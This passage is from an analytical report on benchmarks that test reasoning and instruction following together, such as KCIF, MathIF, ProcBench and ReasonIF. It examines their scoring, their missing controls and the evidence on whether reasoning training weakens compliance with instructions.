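Comparing one model before and after training carries a different risk, because training on instructions can teach the model to write the closing line more reliably. A pattern-based score will then rise even if the model solves no more problems. Having the same judge reread both sets of responses would reveal this.

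Some benchmarks deliberately make the format part of the test. Accuracy falls on MathIF when a prompt adds constraints, and on KCIF when a model must write out an option's text instead of its letter. To measure reasoning, these benchmarks also need a version of each problem without the extra demand.

In a format-free control, the model gets the same problems with the same token limit but no required format, and one judge scores both sets of responses. A single run in each condition may not be enough to detect the format's effect. If 15 answers in 100 change from right to wrong and 11 change the other way, as in the open models that Lee and colleagues tested, a run on 500 problems would show a net loss of about 20 correct answers, with a standard error of about 11. An evaluator would miss a real four-point loss from the format about half the time. Running each problem several times in both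 conditions, or using more problems, makes a loss of that size much easier to detect.

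## Tests that demand a right answer and an obeyed instruction together

Some benchmarks give credit only when a response has the right answer and also follows an added instruction, unlike a format-free control, which keeps the demands of a format out of a reasoning score. MathIF requires both on mathematics problems, and *KCIF* (Knowledge-Conditioned Instruction Following; Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) requires both on multiple-choice questions.

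The IBM team took questions from five existing tests. The harder questions came from MMLU-Pro and MathQA (mathematical word problems). The others came from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (physical common sense) and Winogrande (choosing the word that fits a gap in a sentence). The team attached one of 13 types of instruction to each question, such as printing the correct answer in reverse or in capitals, or listing the wrong options in order.

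### How KCIF scores one item

One PIQA item consists of the words "Butcher Shop" and two options: (A) it will decimate fish from the ocean into digestible pieces, or (B) it will do so to a full cow. The prompt tells the model to print the text of the correct option in reverse, without the option letter. The model may reason first, but it must put its final response after the word "Response:". A program removes surrounding spaces and quotation marks from whatever follows that word and checks whether the rest is identical to the expected string.

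| Final response | Score | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| seceip elbitsegid otni woc lluf a etamiced lliw | 1 | none |
| B | 0 | instruction |
| the text of option B, not reversed | 0 | instruction |
| the text of option A, correctly reversed | 0 | knowledge |
| A | 0 | both |
| the expected string with one letter missing | 0 | unclassified |

Murthy and colleagues listed likely wrong responses to each item in advance so that they could sort the failures. The knowledge errors are the wrong options, with or without the instruction applied. The instruction errors include option letters, unaltered option text and typical mistakes for each type of instruction. The two sets overlap. In one published example, Gemma-2-9B had to fill a gap with "headphone" or "clock" and print its choice in capitals. It responded "clock", which was the wrong word and was not in capitals.

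The lists cover about 80% of failures. Murthy and colleagues treat the rest as probably more severe. Some are, such as responses that never reach an answer, but a single slip near the end of a long reversed sentence is also unclassified. Under exact matching, a model also fails if it drops a full stop or corrects a typo in the original option. Two computer science researchers who tried 75 of the tasks got 98.7% and 94.7% right, and some of their mistakes came from reversing long answers.

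### The 2024 scores

GPT-4o, then one of the leading models, scored 0.81 when it only had to give the option letter and 0.77 when it had to print the option's text. It averaged 0.52 across five groups of added instructions, 36% below its letter-only score. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-72B scored fairly close to each other when they gave letters, at 0.75 and 0.81, but their scores fell by 53% and 37% respectively under the added instructions.

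The paper's abstract gives the loss for large and frontier models as 40% to 50%, but the losses in its results table range from 36% for GPT-4o to 53% for Llama-3.1-70B. The table also lists an average loss of 0.34 (41%) for Llama-3.1-405B, but the losses in that model's five groups average 0.41 (49%). All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would perform.

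### Instructions that should change nothing

Some KCIF instructions apply only to certain answers. For example, one instruction is to add one to the answer if it is a number and otherwise print it unchanged. Murthy and colleagues attached it to a question about preparing windows for winter, where the answer is a sentence about weather stripping, so the model should print that sentence unchanged. They call an instruction a distractor when it has no effect on the answer, and they compare scores on distractors with scores when the model is asked only to print the answer text.

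Distractors lowered scores by 5% to 20% in models of all sizes. For the frontier models, most types lowered scores by 10% to 15%, but those that involved reversing text and changing its case lowered them by 35%. The 35% figure is a poor measure of distraction because some of the loss probably comes from models that failed to reverse a number. These instructions can partly apply, according to a footnote in the paper. Changing the case of "1250" has no effect, but reversing it gives "0521".

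The smaller losses are also hard to interpret, because the model has to decide whether the condition applies. The instruction to add one excludes answers with units, such as "81.6 cm", so a model that responds "82.6 cm" has chosen the right option but misapplied the instruction. Only a switch to a different option would suggest that the distractor had disturbed the model's knowledge or reasoning, but either error lowers the exact-match score.

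### The control that KCIF lacks

Murthy and colleagues conclude that researchers should study knowledge and instruction following jointly. This is good advice for predicting how a model will do on mixed requests, because no one could have predicted GPT-4o's 0.52 from its scores on MMLU-Pro and IFEval. But that score alone does not show that the two abilities interfere with each other. Reversing the 47-character butcher's shop answer is a separate skill, and a difficult one for a model that handles text as tokens. A model without that skill would fail even if the prompt included the correct option.

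A clean test would therefore take three measurements on the same items. Let K be the share of questions the model answers correctly, M the share of correct answers it can reverse when the prompt supplies them, and J the share of items on which it does both in one response. If the two parts are independent and combining them costs nothing, J should equal K × M, so

cost of combining = K × M − J

GPT-4o scored 0.49 on the instructions that manipulate text, and its K was 0.81. If M, the rate at which it correctly manipulates a supplied text, were 0.60, K × M would also be 0.49, and combining the tasks would not have lowered its score. If M were 0.90, K × M would be 0.73, and combining the tasks would have lowered its score by 0.24. KCIF does not measure M, so its results are compatible with either case.

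One group of instructions tells the model to build a string from the last characters of all the answer options, sometimes after sorting them, which it can do without knowing the right answer. A related group has the model work only with the wrong options, so it must answer the question first. The table compares the two groups using the published scores.

| Model | Correct letter | List task, no answer needed | Product | List tasks that need the answer |
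|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

All six models did better on the joint tasks than the product predicts, so these results show no sign that combining the two demands hurts performance. The comparison can't rule that out, though, because the tasks that need the answer are often easier than the control tasks. For example, on a question with two options, the sorted list of wrong answers has only one entry. A control matched for difficulty would probably give a higher M and therefore a higher product.

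The mix of items can also distort the comparison, as in the earlier example of a hundred responses. Long technical options may be harder both to choose between and to reverse, which would push J above K × M and could hide a real drop in performance from combining the tasks. Comparing results item by item is safer. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) does this with the compositionality gap, the share of examples where a model gets each of two steps right alone but gets the combination wrong. For KCIF, this would mean counting the items where a model picks the right option and reverses the supplied text correctly when tested on each separately, but fails when it has to do both.

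### Joint tests with better controls

An item-by-item comparison can still mislead if the model got a question right by luck, since it may fail the next time with or without an extra task. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, therefore kept only questions that a model had solved in all three attempts. They reran these questions alone for a fresh baseline, then put several of them, unchanged, into one prompt. Claude Opus 5's score on GPQA Diamond fell by about seven percentage points when it had to answer ten questions at once.

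The likely cause is that models reason less about each question when there are more of them. With k questions, the reasoning per question shrank roughly in proportion to k^−0.54 (the median exponent across the tested models and datasets), so each of ten questions would get about 29% of its usual tokens. Performance fell most on questions that needed long reasoning, while sets of short factual questions showed no such loss. The models could still solve the hard questions but put less work into them. This is good evidence that combining tasks can lower a recent model's performance, but the study only combined questions with each other, and an instruction about capital letters may not use up reasoning in the same way.

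Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, collected problems that a model had solved and turned features of its successful responses into constraints. If a response had 120 words and used a system of equations, for instance, the new prompt could require both. The model then attempted each problem again with five such constraints. Its earlier response had met all five, so it didn't need a new skill like reversing text.

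Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 96.7% of its correct answers in mathematics, 92.6% in coding and 85.0% on questions that required combining several facts. GPT-4.1 mini kept 94.3% in mathematics but only 50.8% in coding. In a separate experiment with required keywords, eight models satisfied over 94% of the constraints on average but solved only 84% of the mathematics problems they had solved before. Wrong answers that satisfied the constraints would have counted as successes on a benchmark like IFEval.

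However, Qi and colleagues ran a control that makes the effect look smaller. They reworded the mathematics problems to be as long as the constrained prompts, without adding any constraints. On average, six models kept 94.6% of their correct answers with the longer wording and 89.4% with the constraints, so about half of the 10.6-point loss appeared without any added instruction. Qi and colleagues call the loss from rewording negligible, but a loss that size could account for all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 3.3-point loss in mathematics. They report no such control for that model. Some of the remaining loss comes from how answers were scored, because in some failures the model solved the problem but left out a unit or missed the expected pattern.

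Scoring the two parts separately also reveals changes that a joint score could hide. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash under strict constraints. Reasoning reduced constraint violations by 61.6% in GPT-5.2 and 40.0% in Gemini 3 Flash, but raised the rate of factual distortions by 6.0% in both. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) reports that models that followed instructions well when answering from retrieved documents were not always accurate, and vice versa. GPT-5 did well on both, which is compatible with separate abilities.

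### When following the instructions is the reasoning

In KCIF, a scorer can tell separately whether the model chose the right option and whether it reversed the text. *ProcBench* (Fujisawa, Nobe and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether models can carry out a procedure, does not allow separate scores for answering correctly and following instructions, because the correct answer is the result of following the instructions. The prompt gives every step, so the model does not have to search for a method, and it needs little knowledge beyond English, numbers and the order of the alphabet.

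There are 23 types of task, with 240 examples of each, and the examples take 2 to 25 steps. In one example, the model has to delete the letters c, u, h, k, d, o, h and m, one at a time, from the string "hchouumkd" and write down the string after each deletion. The correct sequence is hhouumkd, hhoumkd, houmkd, houmd, houm, hum, um, u.

Suppose a model gets the first four strings right, then deletes two letters at once and writes hum, um, u. Fujisawa and colleagues would score this response in four ways:

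- Prefix match length is the number of correct strings before the first mismatch, which is 4.
- Prefix accuracy divides this by the length of the longer sequence. The correct sequence has eight strings and the model's has seven, so the score is 4/8, or 0.5.
- Sequential match is 1 only if the whole sequence is correct, so here it is 0.
- Final match is 1 if the last string is correct, so here it is 1.

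A benchmark like GSM8K would count only the final match and give this response full marks. The other scores penalise the merged step, although nothing in the response is false. Prefix accuracy also penalises an early mistake far more than a late one. A model that gets only the first string wrong scores 0, even though the other seven are right.

The best of the seven models, o1-preview, got the whole sequence right on 65.6% of the tasks with 2 to 6 steps and 33.3% of those with 17 to 25. GPT-4o scored 39.6% and 20.4%. GPT-4o also converted every model's response into a standard layout before scoring, so mistakes in the conversion could have lowered any of these figures.

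Fujisawa and colleagues describe instruction following as a specialised form of reasoning, and point out that o1-preview and o1-mini, which were known for strong reasoning, did best. ProcBench tasks require multi-step reasoning by this report's definition, because each string depends on the one before, but not by the stricter definition that Nwadike and colleagues use, because the model never has to decide what to do next. Under either definition, ProcBench fails the scoring test of separation. A wrong string is a failure of both reasoning and obedience, so a program can't grade them separately.

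### How small errors add up over many steps

Small error rates add up over a long procedure just as they do over a long list of constraints. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of completing 25 steps without a mistake is

0.98^25 = 0.60

or 60%. To complete 25 steps 90% of the time, the model would need about 99.6% accuracy per step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around to find how many steps a model with accuracy p per step can complete with a given chance of success s:

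number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 98% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 34 steps. Raising its accuracy to 99% roughly doubles that length, to about 69 steps.

ProcBench scores don't fit this formula well. The short tasks average 4 steps, so o1-preview's score of 65.6% implies about 90% accuracy per step. At that rate, only 11% of its responses to the long tasks, which average 21 steps, would be fully correct, but 33.3% were. One reason may be that some responses fail from the start, because a model that misreads the procedure or the required layout will fail a task of any length. Fujisawa and colleagues found that the share of o1-preview's responses with a mistake in the first step stayed nearly constant as the tasks got longer. Averaging over easy and hard types of task could also produce this pattern, because the easy types keep the score up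 on long tasks.

Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 words, then supplied the words one at a time and had the models keep a running total. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the earlier conversation, models without a thinking mode made more mistakes on later steps, but Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not.

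Reasoning models can now follow much longer procedures of this simple kind than ProcBench contains. Given all the words in a single prompt, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More varied arithmetic is still difficult for many open models. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them, including Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on procedures that specified every calculation. Average accuracy fell from 63% on procedures with 5 steps to 20% on those with 95.

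Bad arithmetic and lost steps explain only part of that fall. As the procedures got longer, the share of wrong answers in which the scoring program could find no answer rose from 28.8% to 43.1%. Models also got some answers right by accident. In seven of the ten models that usually showed their steps, 12% to 20% of responses had a correct final answer despite an incorrect intermediate step. The final score therefore depends partly on answer extraction and luck, even though the test was built to isolate the execution of instructions.

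Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of their task separately, a control that KCIF lacks. Models were almost perfect at looking up a number and at adding two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, and faster when they also had to look up each number. Since lookup alone was almost perfect, the faster decline is evidence that combining the two operations itself reduces accuracy. However, both operations were part of a single procedure, so the result does not show that reasoning and instruction following interfere with each other.

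## Whether training for reasoning weakens instruction following

Joint tests show how well a finished model copes with two demands, but they do not show how its training affected either ability. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, argue that the methods that make a model better at reasoning also make it worse at following instructions. Their case has four premises:

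- Reasoning models follow instructions less well than the instruction-tuned models from which developers made them.
- The training for reasoning causes this loss.
- The loss grows with the length of the chain of thought.
- The conflict also runs the other way, so a model that has to obey constraints solves fewer problems.

All four could be true of particular models even if the trade-off is avoidable. A training method that improves one ability without weakening the other would show that developers can avoid it.

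### How MathIF works

Fu and colleagues tested the claim with MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems ranging from GSM8K questions to AIME competition problems. A third of the problems have one constraint, a third have two and a third have three. The 15 constraint types resemble those in IFEval, and a program checks whether each constraint is met.

For a problem with n constraints, let I(C) be 1 if the response meets constraint C and 0 if it does not. The two compliance scores are

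hard accuracy = I(C₁) × I(C₂) × … × I(Cₙ)

soft accuracy = (I(C₁) + I(C₂) + … + I(Cₙ)) / n

A response that meets two of three constraints scores 0 for hard accuracy and 0.67 for soft accuracy. A separate score records whether the mathematical answer is right, regardless of the constraints. Fu and colleagues also ran every problem without constraints as a control.

Of the 23 open reasoning models tested, which had up to 70 billion parameters, Qwen3-14B had the best hard accuracy, 50.71%, and its soft accuracy was 67.06%. It met all the constraints on 71% of the GSM8K problems but only 20% of the harder AIME problems.

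Oddly, soft accuracy often rose when a problem had more constraints. Fu and colleagues suggest that extra constraints may help a model follow each one. But they drew the combinations at random and used only 15 different sets of three, so a simpler explanation is that these sets may have contained more of the easy constraints.

### Better reasoners also comply more

Fu and colleagues write that models that reason more effectively often struggle to comply with instructions. Their scores for the 23 models show the opposite pattern. They do not report the correlation between hard accuracy and correctness on the unconstrained problems, but their published scores give a value of 0.77. Some of those scores are below.

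| Model | All constraints met | Correct without constraints | Correct with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7% | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8% | 72.6% | 70.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.6% | 71.4% | 57.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 22.1% | 59.8% | 36.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.5% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 7.6% | 44.1% | 44.3% |

Model size does not fully explain the correlation. When Fu and colleagues divide the models by size, the correlation is 0.66 for small models, 0.94 for medium and 0.61 for large. These figures are rough because each group has only seven to nine models. The sample also has limited variety, since 12 of the 23 models come from two families, Qwen3 and the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1.

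A positive correlation across models does not refute the claim that training for reasoning weakens instruction following, though. Suppose the same reasoning training raises the mathematics score of each of three models by 20 points and lowers its compliance score by 10.

| Model | Mathematics before | Compliance before | Mathematics after | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
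| Medium | 50 | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| Large | 70 | 70 | 90 | 60 |

The training reduced every model's compliance with instructions, yet reasoning and compliance scores correlate perfectly among the three trained models and at 0.66 across all six versions. Differences in size and earlier training move both scores in the same direction and outweigh the harm from the reasoning training. A different selection of models could produce a negative correlation. Testing whether reasoning training weakens instruction following therefore requires comparing the same model before and after training.

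### Before and after reasoning training

Fu and colleagues made three such comparisons on IFEval. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 90.4%, and the reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it scored 78.7%. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 81.0%, and s1-32B, which was built from it, scored 58.0%. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct scored 80.0%, and OlympicCoder-32B, which was built from it, scored 57.1%. All three reasoning models also scored 9 to 13 points lower than the original models on FollowBench.

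These large drops support the premise that reasoning models follow instructions less well than their predecessors, but they are weaker evidence that learning to reason was the cause. The developers of all three used supervised fine-tuning, training the models to reproduce long worked solutions. Such narrow fine-tuning can make a model forget other skills. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a tradeoff between gains on the target task and forgetting during supervised fine-tuning, with targets that included IFEval and general knowledge as well as arithmetic. A useful control would be to fine-tune the same instruction-tuned model on an equal amount of ordinary text with neither long reasoning nor constraints.

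Fu and colleagues also ran their own training experiments on four Qwen2.5 models, using about 40,000 mathematics problems. They compared supervised fine-tuning on solutions by QwQ-32B (a stronger reasoning model), the same fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning alone. A fourth version added a small reward for using the markers that separate the thinking from the answer. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

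| Training | All constraints met | Average on mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95% | 13.59% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.86% | 23.10% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7.62% | 32.82% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 10.48% | 28.39% |
| Reinforcement learning with a marker reward | 14.52% | 24.80% |

Hard accuracy fell in 15 of the 16 trained versions of the four models, but only Qwen2.5-7B shows a clear loss. The other three models met all the constraints at most 10% of the time before training, so they had little compliance to lose, and a fall of one point is only about four prompts. Even for Qwen2.5-7B, the version trained with the marker reward gained 11 points in mathematics while meeting all the constraints on only six fewer of the 420 prompts. The size of the loss evidently depends on how developers teach reasoning.

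In another experiment, mathematics training improved average compliance with instructions. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning on 7,500 MATH problems. The models' IFEval success rates rose by 6.5 and 7.9 points, although the training rewarded only correct answers.

Wei and colleagues also let each model attempt every prompt 32 times and counted the prompts it passed at least once. On this measure, the IFEval scores fell by 9.8 and 11.4 points. The two results are compatible. Suppose a model passes each of ten prompts on 40% of its attempts. Its average is 40%, and with 32 attempts it will almost certainly pass every prompt at least once. If training makes it always pass five prompts and always fail the other five, its average rises to 50% while its best-of-32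 score falls to 50%. This change helps someone who uses the model once per prompt, but it hurts a developer who later wants to train the model on instructions, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen successful responses that the model sometimes produces.

### Whether long chains of thought are to blame

Fu and colleagues attribute the loss of compliance to the distance a long chain of thought puts between the constraint in the prompt and the final answer. The model may give the constraint less weight by the time it answers. When they sorted responses from three models by chain length, compliance was lower for longer chains. However, harder problems produce longer chains, and MathIF compliance is much lower on hard problems, so difficulty could also explain the pattern. Comparing chains of different lengths on the same problem would separate the two explanations.

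They also changed the length directly by adding the word "Wait" each time DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to stop reasoning, which made it continue. Soft accuracy on the GSM8K problems declined steadily as the number of additions rose from two to eight. This is better evidence that length matters, but making a model continue after it has finished differs from the long reasoning that a hard problem needs.

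In a third experiment, they gave the same model further reinforcement learning with different limits on response length.

| Maximum length in training | All constraints met | Average on mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.14% | 36.13% |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.05% | 28.73% |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.43% | 36.32% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.91% | 40.03% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.29% | 39.82% |

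The extremes fit a trade-off, but the version with a 4,000-token limit does not. Compared with the original, it scored almost four points higher in mathematics and met the constraints on only one fewer prompt. Doubling the limit to 8,000 tokens lowered compliance without improving the mathematics score.

Finally, Fu and colleagues repeated the constraint at the end of the chain of thought. Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while its correctness fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. They treat this as a trade-off between obedience and correctness, but the share of responses that are both right and compliant may well have increased, from 31% to 38% if the two results are independent. The repetition worked much less well for other models. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's soft accuracy rose by less than one point, and its correctness fell from 51.9% to 30.0%. The experiment had no control in which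 the model saw "Wait" and an irrelevant sentence, so some of the lost correctness may come from interrupting the model rather than from reminding it of the constraint.

### What constraints cost in correct answers

Adding constraints lowered correctness in 21 of the 23 models, and the average fell from 59.5% to 50.2%. Some of this loss may come from longer prompts, as the control by Qi and colleagues suggests. Some may also come from answers written in another language or in capitals, which a program could not match.

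Adding constraints reduced correctness by very different amounts in models that reasoned and complied about equally well. Qwen3-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B are within about one point of each other on hard accuracy and on unconstrained correctness. With constraints, Qwen3-32B lost 2.6 points of correctness and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 13.8. If obeying constraints inevitably used up reasoning ability, two such similar models should have had more similar losses.

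Fu and colleagues suspect that supervised fine-tuning on long solutions makes models more fragile than reinforcement learning does. Qi and colleagues reached the same view from tests on mathematics, but their scores do not support it consistently across model sizes and tasks. They compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same size, measuring how many correct answers each model kept under constraints it had already met. In mathematics, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model kept 80.5% and the ordinary one kept 86.5%. At 32 billion parameters, the figures were almost equal, at 92.2% and 92.8%. In coding, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model kept 92.1% of its correct answers, compared with 55.9% for the ordinary one.

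Fu and colleagues also found that in four models, responses that were both right and compliant were rarer than responses that were only right or only compliant, and they infer that models sacrifice one goal to reach the other. But low scores on both goals can produce the same pattern by chance. R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 36.4% of the constrained problems and met all the constraints on 22.1%. If the two were independent, about 8% of its responses would be both right and compliant, 28% only right and 14% only compliant. For this model, only a joint share clearly below 8% would be evidence of a conflict.

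### Asking the same model to reason

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on IFEval and ComplexBench with and without a request to reason step by step. This comparison changes only the prompt, whereas training a new model changes many things at once. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions whose constraints depend on one another. For example, a constraint may apply only if some condition holds.

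In one study, asking models for a chain of thought lowered the IFEval scores of 13 out of 14 models and the ComplexBench scores of all 14. The losses were large mainly in smaller or older models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0% on IFEval, while DeepSeek-V3 fell from 85.2% to 84.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 90.6% to 90.2%. Claude also scored 90.2% with its built-in thinking mode. The differences for DeepSeek-V3 and Claude are too small to distinguish from chance, so the study does not show that reasoning harmed its strongest models.

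Li and colleagues read the responses and found that reasoning helped when a constraint needed preparation, such as producing valid JSON or using the letter "q" six times. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to repeat a request word for word before answering it, which it did correctly with reasoning, whereas without reasoning it opened with an offer to help. Reasoning did harm when the model focused on the content and broke a simple rule, or added something useful that broke one, such as an English translation in a response that had to be entirely in another language.

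They also measured the model's attention to the constraint while it wrote its answer. Attention weights determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. For each step of the answer, they averaged the weights on the constraint's tokens, then compared the averages with and without a chain of thought. In most cases the average was lower with a chain of thought, and it dropped further when reasoning had led to a violation. Some drop is automatic, because the weights at each step sum to one and a chain of thought adds many tokens that share them. The further drop in cases of violation is more informative, although it shows only a correlation. Unlike Fu and colleagues, they found no meaningful link between the length of the reasoning and compliance.

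Li and colleagues then tried four remedies:

- **Worked examples.** Adding corrected examples to the prompt helped a few models but cut Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's IFEval score from 77.3% to 44.5%.
- **Self-reflection.** The model reviewed its first response and could revise it. This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 57.7% to 74.3%, but lowered the ComplexBench scores of 10 out of 14 models.
- **Letting the model choose.** The model decided from the prompt whether to reason. Most models improved, although they often chose to reason when it did not help.
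- **Letting a classifier choose.** A separate small model, trained on examples of when reasoning had helped, made the decision. This improved nearly every model on both benchmarks.

Li and colleagues recommend the classifier, but they measure its benefit against always reasoning. On IFEval, ten of the 13 models with published scores did slightly better when they never reasoned than with the classifier. The self-reflection results are more relevant to the trade-off claim because several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, scored higher with self-reflection than when they answered directly. In these models, extra reasoning improved compliance when it was used to check a draft.

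### Which constraints gain and which lose

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* compares the same models with thinking switched on and off. Thinking lowered the IFEval scores of five Qwen3 models by 0.6 to 3.5 points. It raised the scores of three Hunyuan models from Tencent by 1.5 to 3.3 points and left a fourth unchanged.

These small average changes are the net result of many changes in both directions. With Qwen3-8B, thinking turned 5.2% of the prompts from failures into passes and 6.5% from passes into failures. Compliance improved for constraints that involve planning or counting, such as the number of words, but got worse for constraints that a single slip can break, such as using no commas or ending with an exact phrase.

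The study sorted the constraints into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the division among the Qwen3 models partly reflects how the groups were chosen. The Hunyuan models are a fairer test because the groups were already fixed. In all four, thinking raised scores on the planning constraints by 10.6 to 20.1 points and lowered scores on the exact constraints by 5.3 to 9.6 points. This pattern doesn't support a general loss or gain in instruction following.

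Longer answers caused much of the harm to the exact constraints, because they have more places for a forbidden comma. The loss across the Qwen3 models was 8.5 points overall, but only about two points among answers of similar length. A developer could recover part of the loss by keeping the final answer short, without shortening the reasoning.

Thinking has a similarly mixed effect on more recent models' exact work with letters and strings. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), it lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy in some conditions, including a test of palindromes, and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B's. These tests measure character-level skill rather than instruction following, but models need that skill to meet many exact constraints.

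### Instructions about the reasoning itself

A user may also want to control the chain of thought, for example to read it in their own language or to limit its cost. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow instructions about their chain of thought, using 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense. Each question came with one of six instructions: use a certain language, stay under a word limit, end with a disclaimer, write in JSON, write in capitals or avoid commas. For comparison, the same models also wrote their reasoning in the main response under the same instructions.

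Six open models followed instructions 57.3% of the time in the main response but only 15.6% of the time in the chain of thought. The best of them, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, scored 78.7% and 25.0%. No model wrote its chain of thought in JSON or entirely in capitals when told to. When DeepSeek-R1 had to reason about 10 + 5 in fewer than five words, it began by restating the instruction, which already broke the limit. However, DeepSeek-R1 followed every instruction about language.

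The gap between the two conditions is strong evidence that these models could often follow an instruction but did not apply it to their thinking. Kwon and colleagues suggest that training is responsible, because reinforcement learning usually rewards the answer and puts little weight on the form of the reasoning. This explanation differs from the trade-off claim. A model may fail to follow instructions about its thinking because it was never trained to, rather than because it learned to reason too well.

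Kwon and colleagues also found that models complied less on datasets where they were less accurate. The correlation between accuracy and compliance averaged 0.78, but each correlation comes from only five datasets, so the exact values are unreliable.

They then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on chains of thought they had edited to obey the instructions. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. Further training raised compliance to 44% and cut accuracy to 68%. They attribute the drop in accuracy to overfitting to training examples unlike the test questions. Some of the instructions may also make reasoning harder, since a model that has to think in JSON faces the format tax at every step.

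A later method, from *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026), reduces this side effect. It finds the first place where a chain of thought breaks an instruction and corrects the chain there, instead of replacing it with a new example. The method improved compliance in the reasoning and largely preserved the model's other measured skills.

### Training that improves instruction following without losing reasoning

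If a reasoning model follows instructions badly because its developers neglected instruction following, further training should help. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models on prompts with up to five constraints, increasing the number gradually so that the models received some reward early on. A program checked constraints such as JSON format. For constraints on style, they trained a classifier on the model's own responses, using responses to prompts with the constraint as positive examples and responses to the same prompts without it as negative ones.

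R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's IFEval score rose from 61.7% to 71.7%, while its average over six reasoning and knowledge benchmarks stayed at 52.0%. Its AIME 2025 score fell from 38.7% to 36.0%, but gains on other tests offset the drop. The training also included about 6,400 mathematics and science questions, which exercised skills the model might otherwise have lost.

Ren and colleagues also turned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into a reasoning model, using training examples that included instruction following. Its IFEval score fell by 1.6 points, from 73.9% to 72.3%, while scores fell by 12 to 23 points in the comparisons by Fu and colleagues. The models and types of training differ too much to attribute the whole difference to the examples. Ren and colleagues' method then raised the IFEval score to 83.9% and the reasoning average slightly, from 34.9% to 35.3%, a direct case of one model improving at both.

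Other methods use reasoning to improve compliance. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) found that an ordinary chain of thought often just paraphrased the instructions, which is a good explanation for some of the failures in *When Thinking Fails*. Its training method rewards responses for meeting constraints and filters out those with shallow reasoning. This raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's results by 11.74%, to about the level of an 8-billion-parameter model. *ImpRIF* (2026) found that explicit multi-step reasoning helped models follow complex instructions whose constraints were partly implicit. These results fit the advantage of thinking models on Inverse IFEval and the higher accuracy of models that reason before formatting an answer.

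Training a model to follow instructions can even improve its performance at mathematics. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trained Command R7B only on instruction-following prompts, with another model grading its responses against checklists. Its score rose by 2.0 to 2.6 points on 500 MATH problems and by 3.7 to 4.3 points on AIME 2024.

Wei and colleagues found the opposite when they rewarded their two base models only for meeting constraints. The models became less likely to reach a correct answer at least once in 4 to 32 attempts at an AIME problem. They now began responses with an answer instead of a derivation. The models' predictions changed most at the first token, and controlling how responses began changed the chance of a correct answer. The training had therefore mainly changed the models' habit of working step by step, and may not have erased their ability to do so.

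Training the two skills in sequence did not solve the problem. When instruction training followed mathematics training, compliance improved but mathematics performance dropped sharply. A penalty for moving away from the earlier model preserved most of that performance, but only at the setting where compliance improved least. These results are the best evidence for a real trade-off, because the same models went through both kinds of training in both orders. However, each set-up had only one training run, and the models began without the broad instruction tuning that commercial models receive.

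### Whether the trade-off persists in 2026

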